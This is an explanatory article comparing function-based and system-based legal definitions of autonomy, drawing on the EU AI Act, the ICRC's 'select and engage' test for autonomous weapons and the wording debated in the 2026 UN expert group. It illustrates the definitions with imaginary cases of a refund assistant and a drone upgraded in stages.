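# Function-based and system-based definitions of autonomy in AI regulation

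## What a legal definition of autonomy has to decide

In AI regulation, autonomy is the extent to which a machine carries out a task without a human deciding or acting during it. Some laws and proposed treaties apply only to machines with a degree of autonomy, so their drafters must define where autonomy begins. They have mostly used one of two approaches. A function-based definition covers a machine when it performs a named task, such as selecting a target, without human intervention. A system-based definition covers a machine because of the properties of the whole system. Autonomy matters to lawmakers because regulation usually holds people responsible for what they control. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that a machine that both makes and carries out decisions can break the link between control and responsibility.

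An imaginary online shop buys a software assistant for customer service. At first the assistant drafts replies to complaints, which a clerk corrects and sends. An update lets it answer routine questions by itself. Another connects it to the payment system, where it prepares refunds for the clerk to confirm. The clerk initially reads each refund carefully, but after some months confirms them in batches. The shop then drops the confirmation for refunds under €20, and later raises that limit to €200. Its managers could defend each step as a small convenience. But a regulator whose law covers "autonomous systems" has to identify the step at which the law began to apply, which depends on how the legislature worded its definition.

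### Which tasks, and how far

A machine may do one part of a job entirely alone and leave the rest to a person. Engineers who study how people work with machines have a standard model for separating the parts, from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). It was designed to help decide which functions of a system to automate, and to what extent. The model has four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Thomas Sheridan had earlier helped to draw up a single scale of ten levels, from full human control to full automation. The newer model sets a level for each function separately, since a designer can automate each one a little or a lot.

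In the shop, the two ends of each function might look like this:

| Function | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The clerk finds the order and pastes it in | The assistant fetches order, payment and delivery records |
| Analysing it | The assistant highlights the delivery date | The assistant concludes that the parcel came late through the shop's fault |
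| Choosing an action | The assistant lists what the refund policy allows | The assistant settles on a full refund |
| Carrying it out | The clerk makes the payment | The assistant makes the payment and tells the customer |

A function can be partly automated. In choosing an action, for example, software can recommend one option, or act unless someone objects within a minute.

A total score for autonomy would hide most of what matters. A credit-scoring program may gather and analyse thousands of records without ever acting on them, while a landmine does almost no analysis but acts on what it senses without human intervention. Hayir, in *Defining Weapon Systems with Autonomy* (2022), calls it a misconception to think of autonomy as one spectrum, using armed drones as an example. Most drones can take off and land by themselves, but Hayir thinks it implausible to call them autonomous for that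 reason when people still decide where they fly. Some may also develop their own targets, and that function alone deserves legal attention even if people control all the others.

As Hayir concedes, a legal definition that names the function must still set how much human control has to be missing from it. The words "without human intervention" require almost all of it to be missing, while "varying levels of autonomy" leaves the degree almost entirely open. Engineers have proposed further measures. ALFUS, an American framework for unmanned vehicles that Hayir describes, combines a system's independence from humans with the complexity of its mission and the difficulty of its environment. Identical software could therefore rate higher on a crowded battlefield than on an empty test range.

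### Three kinds of wording

Most of the examples in this field come from two texts. One is the definition of an autonomous weapon by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral and independent humanitarian organisation that states have mandated, chiefly through the Geneva Conventions, to protect people affected by armed conflict. The ICRC cannot make law, so its definition is a proposal to the governments discussing a treaty.

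The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission calls it the first comprehensive legal framework on AI in the world. Its rules for each use of AI depend on the risk, and range from a ban to no obligations.

The ICRC's function-based definition covers weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Article 3 of the AI Act instead uses a system-based definition, which describes an AI system in part as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy".

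A capability-based definition covers what a system can do, regardless of what its makers designed it for or how its owners normally use it. For example, a 2012 US Defense Department directive, which Hayir quotes, counts a weapon as autonomous if it "can select and engage targets" by itself after someone has switched it on. Read literally, this definition includes a weapon whose crew always leaves the autonomous mode switched off.

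Drafters can combine capability wording with either of the other two, and the difference in the text may be a single auxiliary verb. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) uses both versions. Its chapter on definitions refers to weapons that "select and engage" targets, while its executive summary refers to weapons that "can select and engage" them. The two versions are equivalent for a weapon that does nothing else, such as a mine, but give different results for a machine with several modes.

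In the shop's case, the wording of a law affects when it starts to apply. A law on software that *can* pay out money without a human would arguably have applied from the update that connected the assistant to the payment system, if the confirmation step was only a setting that the shop could turn off. A law on software that *does* so would have applied months later, when the shop turned that step off. The AI Act's phrase, which concerns how a system is designed, probably covered the assistant from the start.

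### Scope and duty tier

The scope of a law is the set of systems it applies to. A duty tier is a class of systems within that scope that has its own set of obligations. A law can therefore cover a system but attach few obligations to it. A definition of autonomy can set the boundary of the scope, of a tier, or of both, and people arguing over whether a definition is too broad often do not make clear which boundary they mean.

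The European Commission's guidance treats scope and risk tier as separate questions. The checklist in its *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* starts with whether the product is an AI system, which is a question of scope. Next comes the product's intended purpose, the use its provider says it is meant for, which largely determines the tier. The Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) follow the same order.

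A product can therefore fall under the Act without facing any of its demanding duties. The strict requirements, including risk assessment, activity logs, detailed documentation and human oversight, belong to the high-risk tier, and the European Commission will apply them only from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission also says that the "vast majority" of AI systems in use in the EU fall into the lowest tier, for which the Act has no rules. *Risk levels*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists customer service chatbots among the applications that face minimal rules or none. The shop's assistant would have to let customers know that they are dealing with a machine, but would face few other requirements.

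An assistant that refunds customers for late parcels would not become high-risk under the Act's list of sensitive areas just by acting more independently. As the law firm Arthur Cox reads the draft guidelines, the list cannot make a system high-risk if the system's intended purpose matches none of the listed uses. Refunds for late parcels are not on the list, whether the limit is €20 or €200 and whether or not a clerk looks at them. Credit scoring is on the list, so the assistant would move up a tier if its provider began to sell it for judging who may have a loan.

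The rule can also place a system with little autonomy in the high-risk tier. Software that sorts job applications is one of the European Commission's standard examples of high-risk AI. A legal briefing on Mondaq reports that under the draft guidelines human involvement does not affect the classification, because it cannot change the system's intended purpose. A sorting program that leaves every hiring decision to a recruiter can therefore be subject to far heavier duties than an assistant that spends a company's money unsupervised. That is not necessarily a fault, because the tiers are based on possible harm to health, safety and rights, and a wrongly rejected applicant may well lose more than a customer wrongly refused a refund.

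In July 2026 the EU legislature narrowed the rule that classifies safety components of products as high-risk. According to a recital of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system meant solely for purposes such as automation, convenience or user assistance does not fulfil a safety function. More automation alone is therefore not a reason to treat a component as high-risk.

The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand or predict. The treaty would restrict all other autonomous weapons, for instance by limiting their targets, where they operate and for how long. Both tiers impose limits, so every weapon that met the definition would face some, while a weapon that only navigates by itself would fall outside the definition and face none. Makers and armies would therefore have most reason to argue about what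 the definition covers. Under the AI Act, by contrast, being in scope places little burden on a provider by itself, and the heavier burden depends on the system's tier.

### How autonomy grows a little at a time

Autonomy creep is growth in autonomy through many small additions or changes of use. Its three sources are a new capability, a wider permission, and a human who checks less. All three contributed in the shop, and each leaves very different evidence for a regulator to find.

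A new capability, such as the connection to the payment system, is the easiest change to see because a developer normally has to build and release it. AI agents are systems that pursue a goal over several steps by using tools that act on their environment. Reed and colleagues list what separates them from the language models underneath them. The user still sets the goal, but the agent chooses the means and can change them along the way. It can also call on tools and other AI systems, and act directly on outside systems, for example by making payments. A developer could add these abilities in separate releases, none of which would look like a new kind of product.

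A system's behaviour can also change without a new release for an inspector to examine. Reed and colleagues adopt the term "runtime behavioural drift" for changes in an agent's conduct as its interactions accumulate, and the ICRC has a similar concern about weapons whose functioning changes through machine learning after activation.

A machine can be given wider permission without being changed. When the shop raised its limit from €20 to €200, nobody rewrote any code, and the provider may never have heard of the change. Weapons are a more serious example. The ICRC reports that armed forces have typically used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians were present and almost always with an operator who could step in. It now sees a trend towards looser constraints on where, and against what, such weapons may be used. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General,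 António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, renewed their 2023 call for bans and restrictions, and Al-Monitor (2026) quoted their joint warning that "the risks have intensified". The same report included the observation that these weapons "are used in broader environments", a change in use that need not involve any change in design.

The third source is the hardest to detect, because neither the software nor the rules for its use have to change. The shop's clerk kept confirming every refund, as the procedure required, long after confirmation had stopped affecting which refunds went out. This is nominal approval, a human approval step that exists formally but seldom changes what the machine does. Parasuraman and colleagues had already warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people who act on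 an AI's recommendations will at some point stop judging for themselves and "just rubber-stamp" them. They still hold that this does not shift responsibility, and that the regulated firm must counter the risk through training and organisation.

That is a reasonable answer to who is liable, but it does not help with classification, which can depend heavily on the approval step. A decision-support system is software that recommends a decision for a human to formally make, and the ICRC leaves such systems out of its analysis of autonomous weapons. Yet one officer may weigh each recommended target while another, using the same program under the same written orders, accepts all of them within seconds. To tell these cases apart, an inspector would need to know how long each approval took and how often the officer refused.

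## The ICRC's test: selecting and attacking targets without human intervention

The ICRC's definition concerns the time between the moment a person switches a weapon on and the moment it strikes. In the position paper that the ICRC published in October 2025, an autonomous weapon works in four steps:

1. A person activates the weapon.
2. Its sensors pick up signals from the surroundings, such as heat, movement, shape, weight, sound or radio waves.
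3. The weapon compares those signals with a generalised target profile, which describes a type of target and not one particular object. A profile might be the radar signature of a kind of military vehicle, or its speed and direction.
4. A match triggers the use of force.

"Without human intervention" refers only to steps 2 to 4. A weapon still meets the definition if people write the profile, choose the area and switch the weapon on, but they do not choose the specific object it hits. A gunner who fires at a tank is aiming at that particular tank, while someone who activates an autonomous weapon has in mind a type of tank, an area and a period of time. In the summary it added to the paper in 2026, the ICRC stresses that the user cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where.

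In most modern weapons, software compares the sensor data with the target profile, but the ICRC's definition does not require software. A pressure mine's sensor is a plate and its target profile is a weight, so anything heavy enough sets off the charge.

### From a seminar topic to a proposed treaty

Modern weapons automate many functions, including navigation, flight control and checks on their own condition. The ICRC introduced the term "critical functions" for the few that raise legal and ethical problems. Its report on a March 2014 expert meeting, as quoted by Hayir, described weapons that can "independently select and attack targets" and named four critical functions: acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking. A year later, the ICRC cut the list to selecting and attacking. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) traces the change to an April 2015 statement that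 broadened "select" to include searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) reports on a second meeting, held in Versoix, Switzerland, with 20 states and 14 experts. It uses the two-function definition, with the long explanation of "select" in brackets. The ICRC told participants that it was using the definition to discuss the full range of relevant weapons, including some already in service that do not necessarily raise legal issues, and not to establish a ban. One participant supported this broad starting point because it would let the group study which features of existing weapons keep their use lawful. Another warned that states would need a narrower definition before they could agree on regulation.

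That warning matters more now than it did in 2016, when meeting the definition only made a weapon a topic of discussion. The ICRC has since proposed a treaty based on nearly the same wording, under which a weapon that meets the definition would be banned or restricted.

The 2025 paper replaces "attack" with "engage", which means applying force, and leaves out the explanation of "select". The ICRC's own usage has varied. Sari reports that in 2025 the ICRC proposed that a UN expert group negotiating a text on these weapons should name identification as a separate function, reversing its view of 2015 to 2018. But the ICRC's position paper, published weeks later, still names two functions.

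### Why these two functions

The ICRC chose this test because of international humanitarian law, the law of war. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, take feasible precautions, and not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. The ICRC argues that these rules depend on human decisions, because states and armed groups are abstract entities that cannot apply a rule themselves. Some of the rules explicitly address "those who plan or decide upon an attack". On this view, a person must judge whether each attack is lawful in its circumstances and cannot hand that judgement to a machine.

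Unlike autonomous landing, autonomous target selection affects this judgement, because the person who activates the drone has to judge a strike before knowing what the target will be. The ICRC concludes that commanders must assess all possible strikes in advance, for the whole area and period in which the weapon is active. It considers this possible only under strict limits, which is why its proposed treaty includes restrictions.

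At the 2016 meeting, the ICRC explained that its definition depends on the role of the human, not on the degree of autonomy. How advanced a weapon is therefore doesn't matter, and the definition includes weapons that their makers call "highly automated" as well as those they call "fully autonomous". All raise the same questions: whether the weapon can respect the law in its intended use, whether anyone would be responsible if it did not, and whether it is ethically acceptable for a machine to pick targets at all. A speaker at the meeting added that automated and autonomous systems do not differ technically, since both can run without a human after activation. The other two speakers in the session agreed that there is no clear line between them.

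Some governments have nevertheless tried to draw a line between automated and autonomous weapons. Hayir finds that they usually did so to keep existing weapons out of the discussion. Italy, for example, told the UN group in 2018 that the definition should exclude automated weapons that follow fixed rules and behave entirely predictably. Estonia and Finland pointed out that year that automated systems can be unpredictable too. This weakens Italy's proposal, because a government would have to test a weapon's predictability to find out whether the rules on autonomous weapons applied to it.

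### What falls inside and outside

Because the test does not depend on how sophisticated a system is, it covers some very old weapons as well as some very new ones, and excludes a good deal of advanced software.

| Weapon or function | What the machine does by itself | Inside the definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-vehicle mine | Explodes under enough weight | Yes |
| Sensor-fused munition | Senses a vehicle that fits its profile and fires at it | Yes |
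| Harpy loitering munition | Circles an area until it detects a hostile radar, then dives onto it | Yes |
| Phalanx close-in defence gun | Detects, tracks and shoots at missiles that approach a ship | Yes |
| Trophy active protection system | Fires metal balls at a rocket that would hit the tank it protects | Yes |
| Sentry Tech border gun | Detects and identifies people, but an operator fires by remote control | No |
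| Navigation | Finds its way to a place | No |
| Locking on to a pre-defined target | Follows an object that a person chose | No |
| Decision-support system | Recommends targets | No |

Phalanx entered service in 1980, so by this definition navies have used autonomous weapons for over four decades. Some weapons in the table also have manual modes, but the ICRC counts existing weapons that "have modes that function in this manner" as well as those that always do.

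Mines are the most disputed example. The ICRC calls them "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. Armed forces used them with few restrictions until the humanitarian consequences led states to write special treaties, which supports the ICRC's argument for early regulation. Sari excludes mines from the definition because selecting means choosing between alternatives, and a mine only reacts to whatever touches it. Many governments in the UN group also exclude them, partly because an existing treaty already covers mines. The ICRC uses "select" more broadly, so that a weapon can select a target without choosing anything, as long as no person has determined which object will set it off.

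Decision-support systems fall outside the ICRC's definition because they apply no force. Sari describes two such systems. Project Maven, an American military programme, detects and classifies objects in drone video and satellite images. Israel's Habsora reportedly compares phone, image and location data to suggest targets. At least one human decision separates the output of such a system from an attack, although Sari notes that some systems may reduce that decision to a confirmation. The ICRC's definition does not address how much a hurried human confirmation is worth. The ICRC deals with decision-support systems in a separate submission to the UN Secretary-General.

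### The American version

In January 2023, the US Defense Department updated Directive 3000.09, its 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons. The definition hardly changed and still covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets" by itself. The ICRC defines these weapons in nearly the same way, although it and the Defense Department disagree about whether a new treaty is needed.

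The directive also has a category for semi-autonomous weapons, which the ICRC's paper lacks. Sari quotes the directive's description of these weapons as "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The ICRC excludes such weapons because they lock on to pre-defined targets.

The American definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon can do, while the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what someone intends it to do. Read literally, both could fit a missile that can attack any warship in its search area but that its makers intend only for the ship an operator has chosen. The phrase "specific target groups" is also ambiguous. It might mean five trucks that the operator has watched leave a depot, or every truck in a valley. In the second case, the operator has chosen something very close to a profile.

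How an operator uses a missile that finds its target only after launch can determine whether the missile selects targets itself. The US government told the UN group in 2025 that an operator generally fires such a missile expecting it to find and lock on to the target the operator means to hit. Sari argues that if the operator instead lets it hit any target of a certain class within a wide area, the missile begins to select targets itself, even though nobody has modified it.

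### One drone, five upgrades

An imaginary manufacturer sells a small attack drone that a pilot flies by remote control, and then improves it in five releases.

| Release | What the drone now does by itself | What the operator still does | Does the ICRC's test apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Navigation | Flies to an area and back | Finds a target and steers the attack | No |
| 2. Tracking | Keeps its camera on an object that the operator has marked | Decides to attack and steers | No |
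| 3. Terminal guidance | Steers itself into the marked object, even if the radio link fails | Chooses the object and orders the attack | No |
| 4. Target recommendation | Searches the area and marks whatever matches a profile | Approves or refuses each strike | No |
| 5. Engagement of any match | Searches, matches and strikes | Sets the profile and the area, and activates the drone | Yes |

The test first applies at release 5. In the American scheme, releases 3 and 4 would normally count as semi-autonomous, and release 5 would be autonomous.

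Release 5 may be the smallest technical change of the five. The drone in release 4 already searches, detects, identifies and tracks, which is nearly everything that the ICRC's 2016 definition included in "select". The manufacturer only has to remove the wait for approval, so most of the engineering happens before the definition applies. Under wording based on capability, such as the American "can", a lawyer could argue that release 4 already meets the definition if the user can switch off the approval step. The ICRC's remark about weapons with autonomous modes supports this argument, at least where the maker provides such a mode.

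Release 3 also has a weak point when the drone loses sight of its target. Suppose the operator marks a truck, the truck drives behind some trees, and the drone detects a truck coming out on the other side. If the software confirms that this is the same truck, the operator's choice still determines what the drone hits. If it accepts any truck of that type, it has matched an object to a profile and selected a target by itself. An inspector would need to know which of these the software does to classify the drone, and a buyer may never have asked.

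A similar case has already arisen with a real weapon, the SPICE-250 guided bomb. In June 2019 its Israeli maker, Rafael, announced that the bomb could now recognise targets automatically. In normal use, according to the company material that Sari cites, the pilot chooses a type of target and allocates a particular one to each bomb, which corresponds to release 3. Rafael said that the customer's policy and rules of engagement would determine whether a bomb that could not find its target was allowed to attack another, and that a later upgrade might let the bomb select a second target automatically. The customer or a software update could thus move the bomb towards release 5 without any change to its airframe or explosive.

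The Turkish Kargu drone, in service since 2020, is harder to classify. Hayir reports that its maker, STM, says an operator performs every strike, and that STM's chief executive has said the drone attacks only after the operator confirms. But an STM video advertises an autonomous mode as well as a manual one. Hayir concludes that the Kargu is an autonomous weapon whichever mode its users choose. The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion, because one of the abilities in the video is attacking coordinates that someone has entered, and in that case a person has already chosen where the strike will land.

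A UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya used the Kargu-2 drone against retreating fighters in March 2020, and said the drone had a true "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari cautions that the account, even if accurate, does not establish that the drone carried out the whole target selection process on board. The ICRC's test would still apply if the drone only found and struck an object that matched a profile.

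Speakers at the 2016 meeting had expected autonomy to arrive in this way. One predicted that more autonomous weapons would come from new combinations of existing technology, and gave the example of loitering munitions that still needed a human to choose the target but could later operate without one. The loitering munitions in the ICRC report ranged from the TARES, with a flight time of four hours and a 20 kg warhead, to the Hero 30, with a flight time of half an hour and a 0.5 kg warhead.

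### What it takes to select a target

Hayir agrees with the ICRC's focus on "critical functions" but thinks the ICRC has not defined the term precisely enough. Hayir considers a function critical if making it autonomous makes a breach of the law of war substantially more likely, which depends on how closely the function bears on the encounter between weapon and target. Hayir applies this test to five groups of functions that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute drew from a study of 381 weapon systems. Targeting is critical under this test, but mobility and "health management", such as refuelling and self-repair, are not. Cooperation between machines is not critical yet, though Hayir expects that it may become so if swarms begin to make decisions that humans cannot follow.

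Intelligence functions, which gather and process information, are critical only when an attack depends on them. A machine that maps terrain does not choose what to attack, but software that ranks threats may do most of the target development. Hayir would therefore examine each weapon separately. This is more accurate than using a fixed list but harder to apply as law, because two inspectors could disagree about how much an attack depended on the same threat-ranking program.

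Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, starts from how armed forces choose targets. In NATO doctrine, selection is a long process of elimination. Political leaders approve types of target, and analysts identify candidates and collect information on them. Lawyers and commanders check, rank and approve the candidates, and just before the attack someone has to confirm that the object in view is the approved target. An autonomous weapon takes over only some of this work, mostly near the end, so Sari concludes that target selection is never wholly automatic.

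The same is true of the accompanying legal duty. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. Sari divides this duty into four elements and works out who would perform each with two weapons, the existing Harpy and a weapon like the SPICE-250. Sari imagines sending the second weapon to search for several types of target, such as mobile air defences and self-propelled guns, without knowing where any of them are.

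| Element of verification | Harpy | Weapon like the SPICE-250, in Sari's scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The weapon listens for radar signals in its area | The weapon searches its area with a camera |
| Assessing its reliability | The weapon compares each signal with a stored library | The weapon compares each object with features it has learned |
| Deciding what is legally a military target | People, before launch | People, before launch |
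| Settling on the particular object | The weapon, which then strikes at once | The weapon, which ranks the candidates, follows one and confirms the match |

In both cases, people set beforehand how certain a match has to be, but the camera-guided weapon has to do much more than the Harpy. The Harpy recognises a hostile radar by the signal that defines it as a target. The camera-guided weapon relies on appearance, so its accuracy depends on how reliably the learned features distinguish a mobile gun from, say, a crane lorry. It also has to keep following the right object until it strikes. Sari adds that if the weapon kept adjusting its own profiles, it would become hard to say whether it was applying a human legal decision or making a new one.

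The ICRC's definition covers both weapons equally. A weapon meets it once it selects and engages targets without human intervention, and any autonomy added after that makes no difference. A Harpy upgraded with a camera, more types of target and a way of ranking them would be an autonomous weapon both before and after the upgrade. Only the tiers of the proposed treaty could treat the two versions differently, for example by banning the new one if its effects had become too hard to predict.

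Sari's analysis also casts doubt on the ICRC's reason for choosing these functions. The duty to verify applies to the particular object that the weapon will hit. Knowing that rocket launchers are military targets does not establish whether the object in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. When a person activates an autonomous weapon, there is no particular object yet, so in Sari's view that person cannot complete the duty at that point, and the machine has to perform the rest. If the law forbade machines to perform any part of a legal assessment, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, which the ICRC does not claim.

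The ICRC holds that machines may carry out technical tasks while people determine lawfulness, and that strict limits can let people assess every strike in advance. This is convincing for a weapon that attacks radars in an area where only the enemy has them. It is much less convincing for a weapon that has to tell one vehicle from another on a busy road, because recognising a vehicle there is almost the same act as judging whether it is a lawful target.

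The definition is still usable despite this dispute. Sari recommends keeping "select and engage" and reading "select" broadly, so that it includes identification. If selecting meant only giving final approval, a weapon would fall outside the definition even if a human approved everything the machine proposed. Sari thinks the broad reading prevents this, but it may not, because a person who presses the approval button has still intervened, however much "select" includes.

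### The test and the functions beside it

The best argument for the ICRC's test is that an inspector can ask the same question about any weapon: after activation, did a person choose the object that it struck? The answer does not depend on whether the weapon contains a spring or a neural network, or on what the manufacturer calls it. The question also concerns the point at which the law of war expects someone to have made a judgement.

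The test also separates whether a weapon is autonomous from whether it is lawful. Hayir compares this with mines. A treaty bans anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines, yet both are still considered mines. Similarly, Phalanx can be an autonomous weapon and still be lawful at sea, where few civilians are present. Governments whose definitions exclude Phalanx from the discussion lose the chance to learn from its failures, including an incident in which it misidentified a target and fired on friendly forces.

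However, a definition that looks only at two functions leaves out related functions that can cause harm or determine what the critical functions do. A speaker at the 2016 meeting gave the example of a ground robot with strict limits on what it may attack but complete freedom in how it gets there. It could drive through a village and injure civilians on the way to a lawful target. According to the ICRC report, another speaker regarded mobility as a key feature that could make future weapons less predictable, because both the machine and its surroundings become more complex. This counts against Hayir's view that mobility is never critical. In the imaginary drone, too, the route determines what the camera records, and the recommendation software determines which of those objects the operator considers, so the operator has no say over a vehicle that the software fails to mark.

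The ICRC holds that autonomy in these functions does not "of itself" make a weapon autonomous, but it does not claim that the functions are harmless. Existing law still binds whoever uses the weapon, so a commander whose robot injures villagers may have failed to take the required precautions, however the robot is classified. The proposed treaty's limits on area and duration would also restrict where an autonomous weapon could travel and for how long.

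This answer works well for weapons that meet the definition, but only partly for those that do not. The drone in release 4 would face none of the treaty's special limits, although changing one software setting would turn it into release 5. Whether anyone noticed that change would depend on other rules, such as the legal review of modified weapons. The ICRC could cover such drones by adding navigation and target recommendation to its list, but the definition would then include a large share of modern military equipment. Some participants in 2016 already thought two functions were too many.

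## Whole-system thresholds and the UN's 2026 capability wording for weapons

The United Kingdom, China and France each proposed a definition with a much higher threshold than the ICRC's, covering only weapons that are autonomous as a whole. Finding and striking a target without human help would not be enough to qualify, and all three definitions leave out weapons that have done this for decades.

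### Three definitions of a fully autonomous weapon

The British Ministry of Defence's 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft describes an autonomous system as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and able to choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. It treats less capable systems as automated. The Phalanx gun and the Harpy fall outside the definition because neither understands the intent behind its use. The doctrine also stated that Britain had no armed autonomous aircraft and did not intend to develop any, a commitment that was easy to keep because the definition set such a high threshold.

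In 2018 a House of Lords committee criticised the definition as out of step with those of most other governments. By 2023 the ministry had abandoned it, telling Parliament that it had no official definition and that a narrow one could soon be out of date. The old definition was also hard to apply, because an inspector cannot measure understanding. In 2017 it seemed to exclude every existing machine. Today a drone with an onboard language model might turn a vague order, such as keeping a bridge closed, into a plan of its own, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether it had understood the order.

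China's 2018 position paper for the UN expert group lists five characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons: the weapon is lethal, works without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it has started ("impossibility for termination"), kills regardless of conditions and targets, and learns from its surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon needs all five, almost nothing qualifies. A ship's crew can switch Phalanx off, and the Harpy attacks only radars and does not learn. Even an anti-personnel mine is excluded because it does not learn, although it kills soldiers and children alike without human control and nobody can call it off.

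The list is also a weak basis for a ban, because a weapon that kills regardless of its target already violates the law of war. A treaty limited to such weapons would prohibit very little that is now lawful. In 2022 China kept the five characteristics but used them to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it said a treaty should ban. "Acceptable" ones could be highly autonomous as long as humans could suspend them at any time. The list had previously determined which weapons fell within scope, and now it determined which duties applied to them. Phalanx could therefore be an acceptable autonomous weapon.

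In a 2016 paper for the UN talks, France said that the term implied "a total absence of human supervision", with no communication or control link to military commanders, and that no such weapons existed yet. The French defence ministry's ethics committee built on this in 2021, advising France to renounce fully autonomous weapons but allow partially autonomous ones that commanders use within set limits. France kept this distinction in 2022, when it and six other European states proposed outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and regulating the rest. A crew watches Phalanx, and an officer decides where and when to launch a Harpy, so neither is fully autonomous in the French sense.

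The governments want narrow definitions mainly so that they can keep useful weapons already in service. Czechia made this argument in August 2026, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the expert group's debate. The Czech delegate warned against wording that would automatically include air defences and the systems that protect vehicles from rockets. These have to respond to incoming threats under strict time limits, and they protect civilians as well as soldiers.

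That is a good reason not to ban such weapons, but China's 2022 paper and the French split would both let a treaty cover them without a ban. A whole-system threshold also gives a regulator no warning. The imaginary drone in the previous section could receive all five upgrades, and end up striking any vehicle that fits a profile, without meeting the British or Chinese definition. It would not be fully autonomous in the French sense either, as long as its crew could still watch and recall it.

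### How the UN wording changed

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that bans or restricts particular weapons. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a text. From 2024 to 2026 its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, led 30 days of formal meetings on a draft that he revised as governments commented. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens by describing a lethal autonomous weapon system. A reworked description became paragraph 25 of the report that the group adopted on 4 September 2026.

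| Element | December 2025 draft | Paragraph 25, as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| What makes up the system | A "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components | A combination of the same parts "operating together" |
| What it can do | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
| Deadly effect | Not in the main sentence | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
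| Missing human role | No intervention by an operator "in the execution of these tasks" | No intervention "by a human being operating the system" |

Both versions combine a function-based definition with capability wording. Neither requires the machine to understand orders, learn or escape its commanders' control, so both omit the British, Chinese and French thresholds.

An early version of the chair's draft, from 2024, used "identify and/or select", so a machine that engaged a target had to perform only one of those two tasks to be covered. Later versions join all three tasks with "and", which could narrow the text. Suppose an analyst identifies ten vehicles as enemy rocket launchers, and a drone then decides which of them to strike. The drone selects and engages, but a human has done the identifying, so a lawyer could argue that the text does not cover the drone. Sari and the ICRC's older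 papers read "select" broadly enough to include identification, and on that reading, naming identification separately invites this argument. Supporters of the later wording can answer that "identify" makes explicit a task that a narrow reading of "select" might omit. An army that left identification to software could not then claim that the text did not cover what the software was doing.

The group added the words about loss of life late. South Korea wanted the main sentence to mention lethal force or death, and on 31 August the chair put "lethal force" into the draft to end a deadlock. Panama's delegate objected that the law of war protects civilians from injury as well as death, and asked whether a weapon that caused a civilian to lose a limb would now fall outside the definition. The group compromised by mentioning loss of life in the main sentence and covering other uses in sub-paragraph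 (b). The December version of (b) kept a weapon within the definition even if someone could use it just to injure people or damage objects.

Coverage therefore depends on whether the weapon can kill. A loitering munition sent against an unstaffed radar is still covered, because the same munition could kill a crew. A device that could only tangle small drones in a net would probably not be covered, although it might meet the ICRC's test, which requires force but not death.

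### A category of targets or a chosen group

People always decide something about an autonomous weapon's targets, if only by writing the software, so sub-paragraph (a) sets how much they can decide before the weapon no longer counts as selecting targets itself. It does this in two sentences, which Spain's delegate described as a compromise between opposing positions. Under one, the characterization still covers a weapon even if people have determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics. Under the other, it does not cover a weapon if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined the specific target, or the "specific group of targets", that the weapon will engage.

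The December draft had only the rule that keeps weapons within the definition, without the exclusion. The exclusion worried several governments because of the word "group". Bangladesh argued that a "specific group of targets" could be a broad category from which the machine picks individual objects. It preferred "a group of specific targets", which would mean that a human had determined each one. The ICRC, Panama and Colombia also favoured that order. The chair refused because a group of specific targets is just several specific targets, so the word "group" would add nothing. Mexico proposed deleting both "specific" and "group of", which would have ended the argument, but delegates did not discuss that version to the end.

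Shortly before the report's adoption, the chair, in den Bosch, instead explained the phrase aloud, setting out "the understandings on which the Group has proceeded", according to an automatic United Nations transcript that is not an official record. Under these understandings, a specific group is one that the attackers themselves have determined, such as a particular formation. The wording still covers a weapon sent against a category or class within which the system itself determines which objects to engage.

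This resolves the ambiguity in the American directive's phrase "specific target groups". Paragraph 25 does not cover a drone sent after the five trucks that an operator watched leave a depot, but it covers one sent after every truck of that type in a valley, even if the valley contains only five.

Ireland's delegate pointed out that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels. The five trucks may have unloaded their ammunition and picked up refugees by the time the drone reaches them. Brazil proposed adding a reference to the moment and circumstances of the attack, and many delegations supported it. On 31 August the chair added words about "the moment of engagement" to the draft to address weapons that lie dormant for a long time after people have set their targets. Without some such limit, a weapon that strikes a group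 of vehicles on Friday could fall outside the characterization because a commander chose them on Monday.

### Why capability matters more than use

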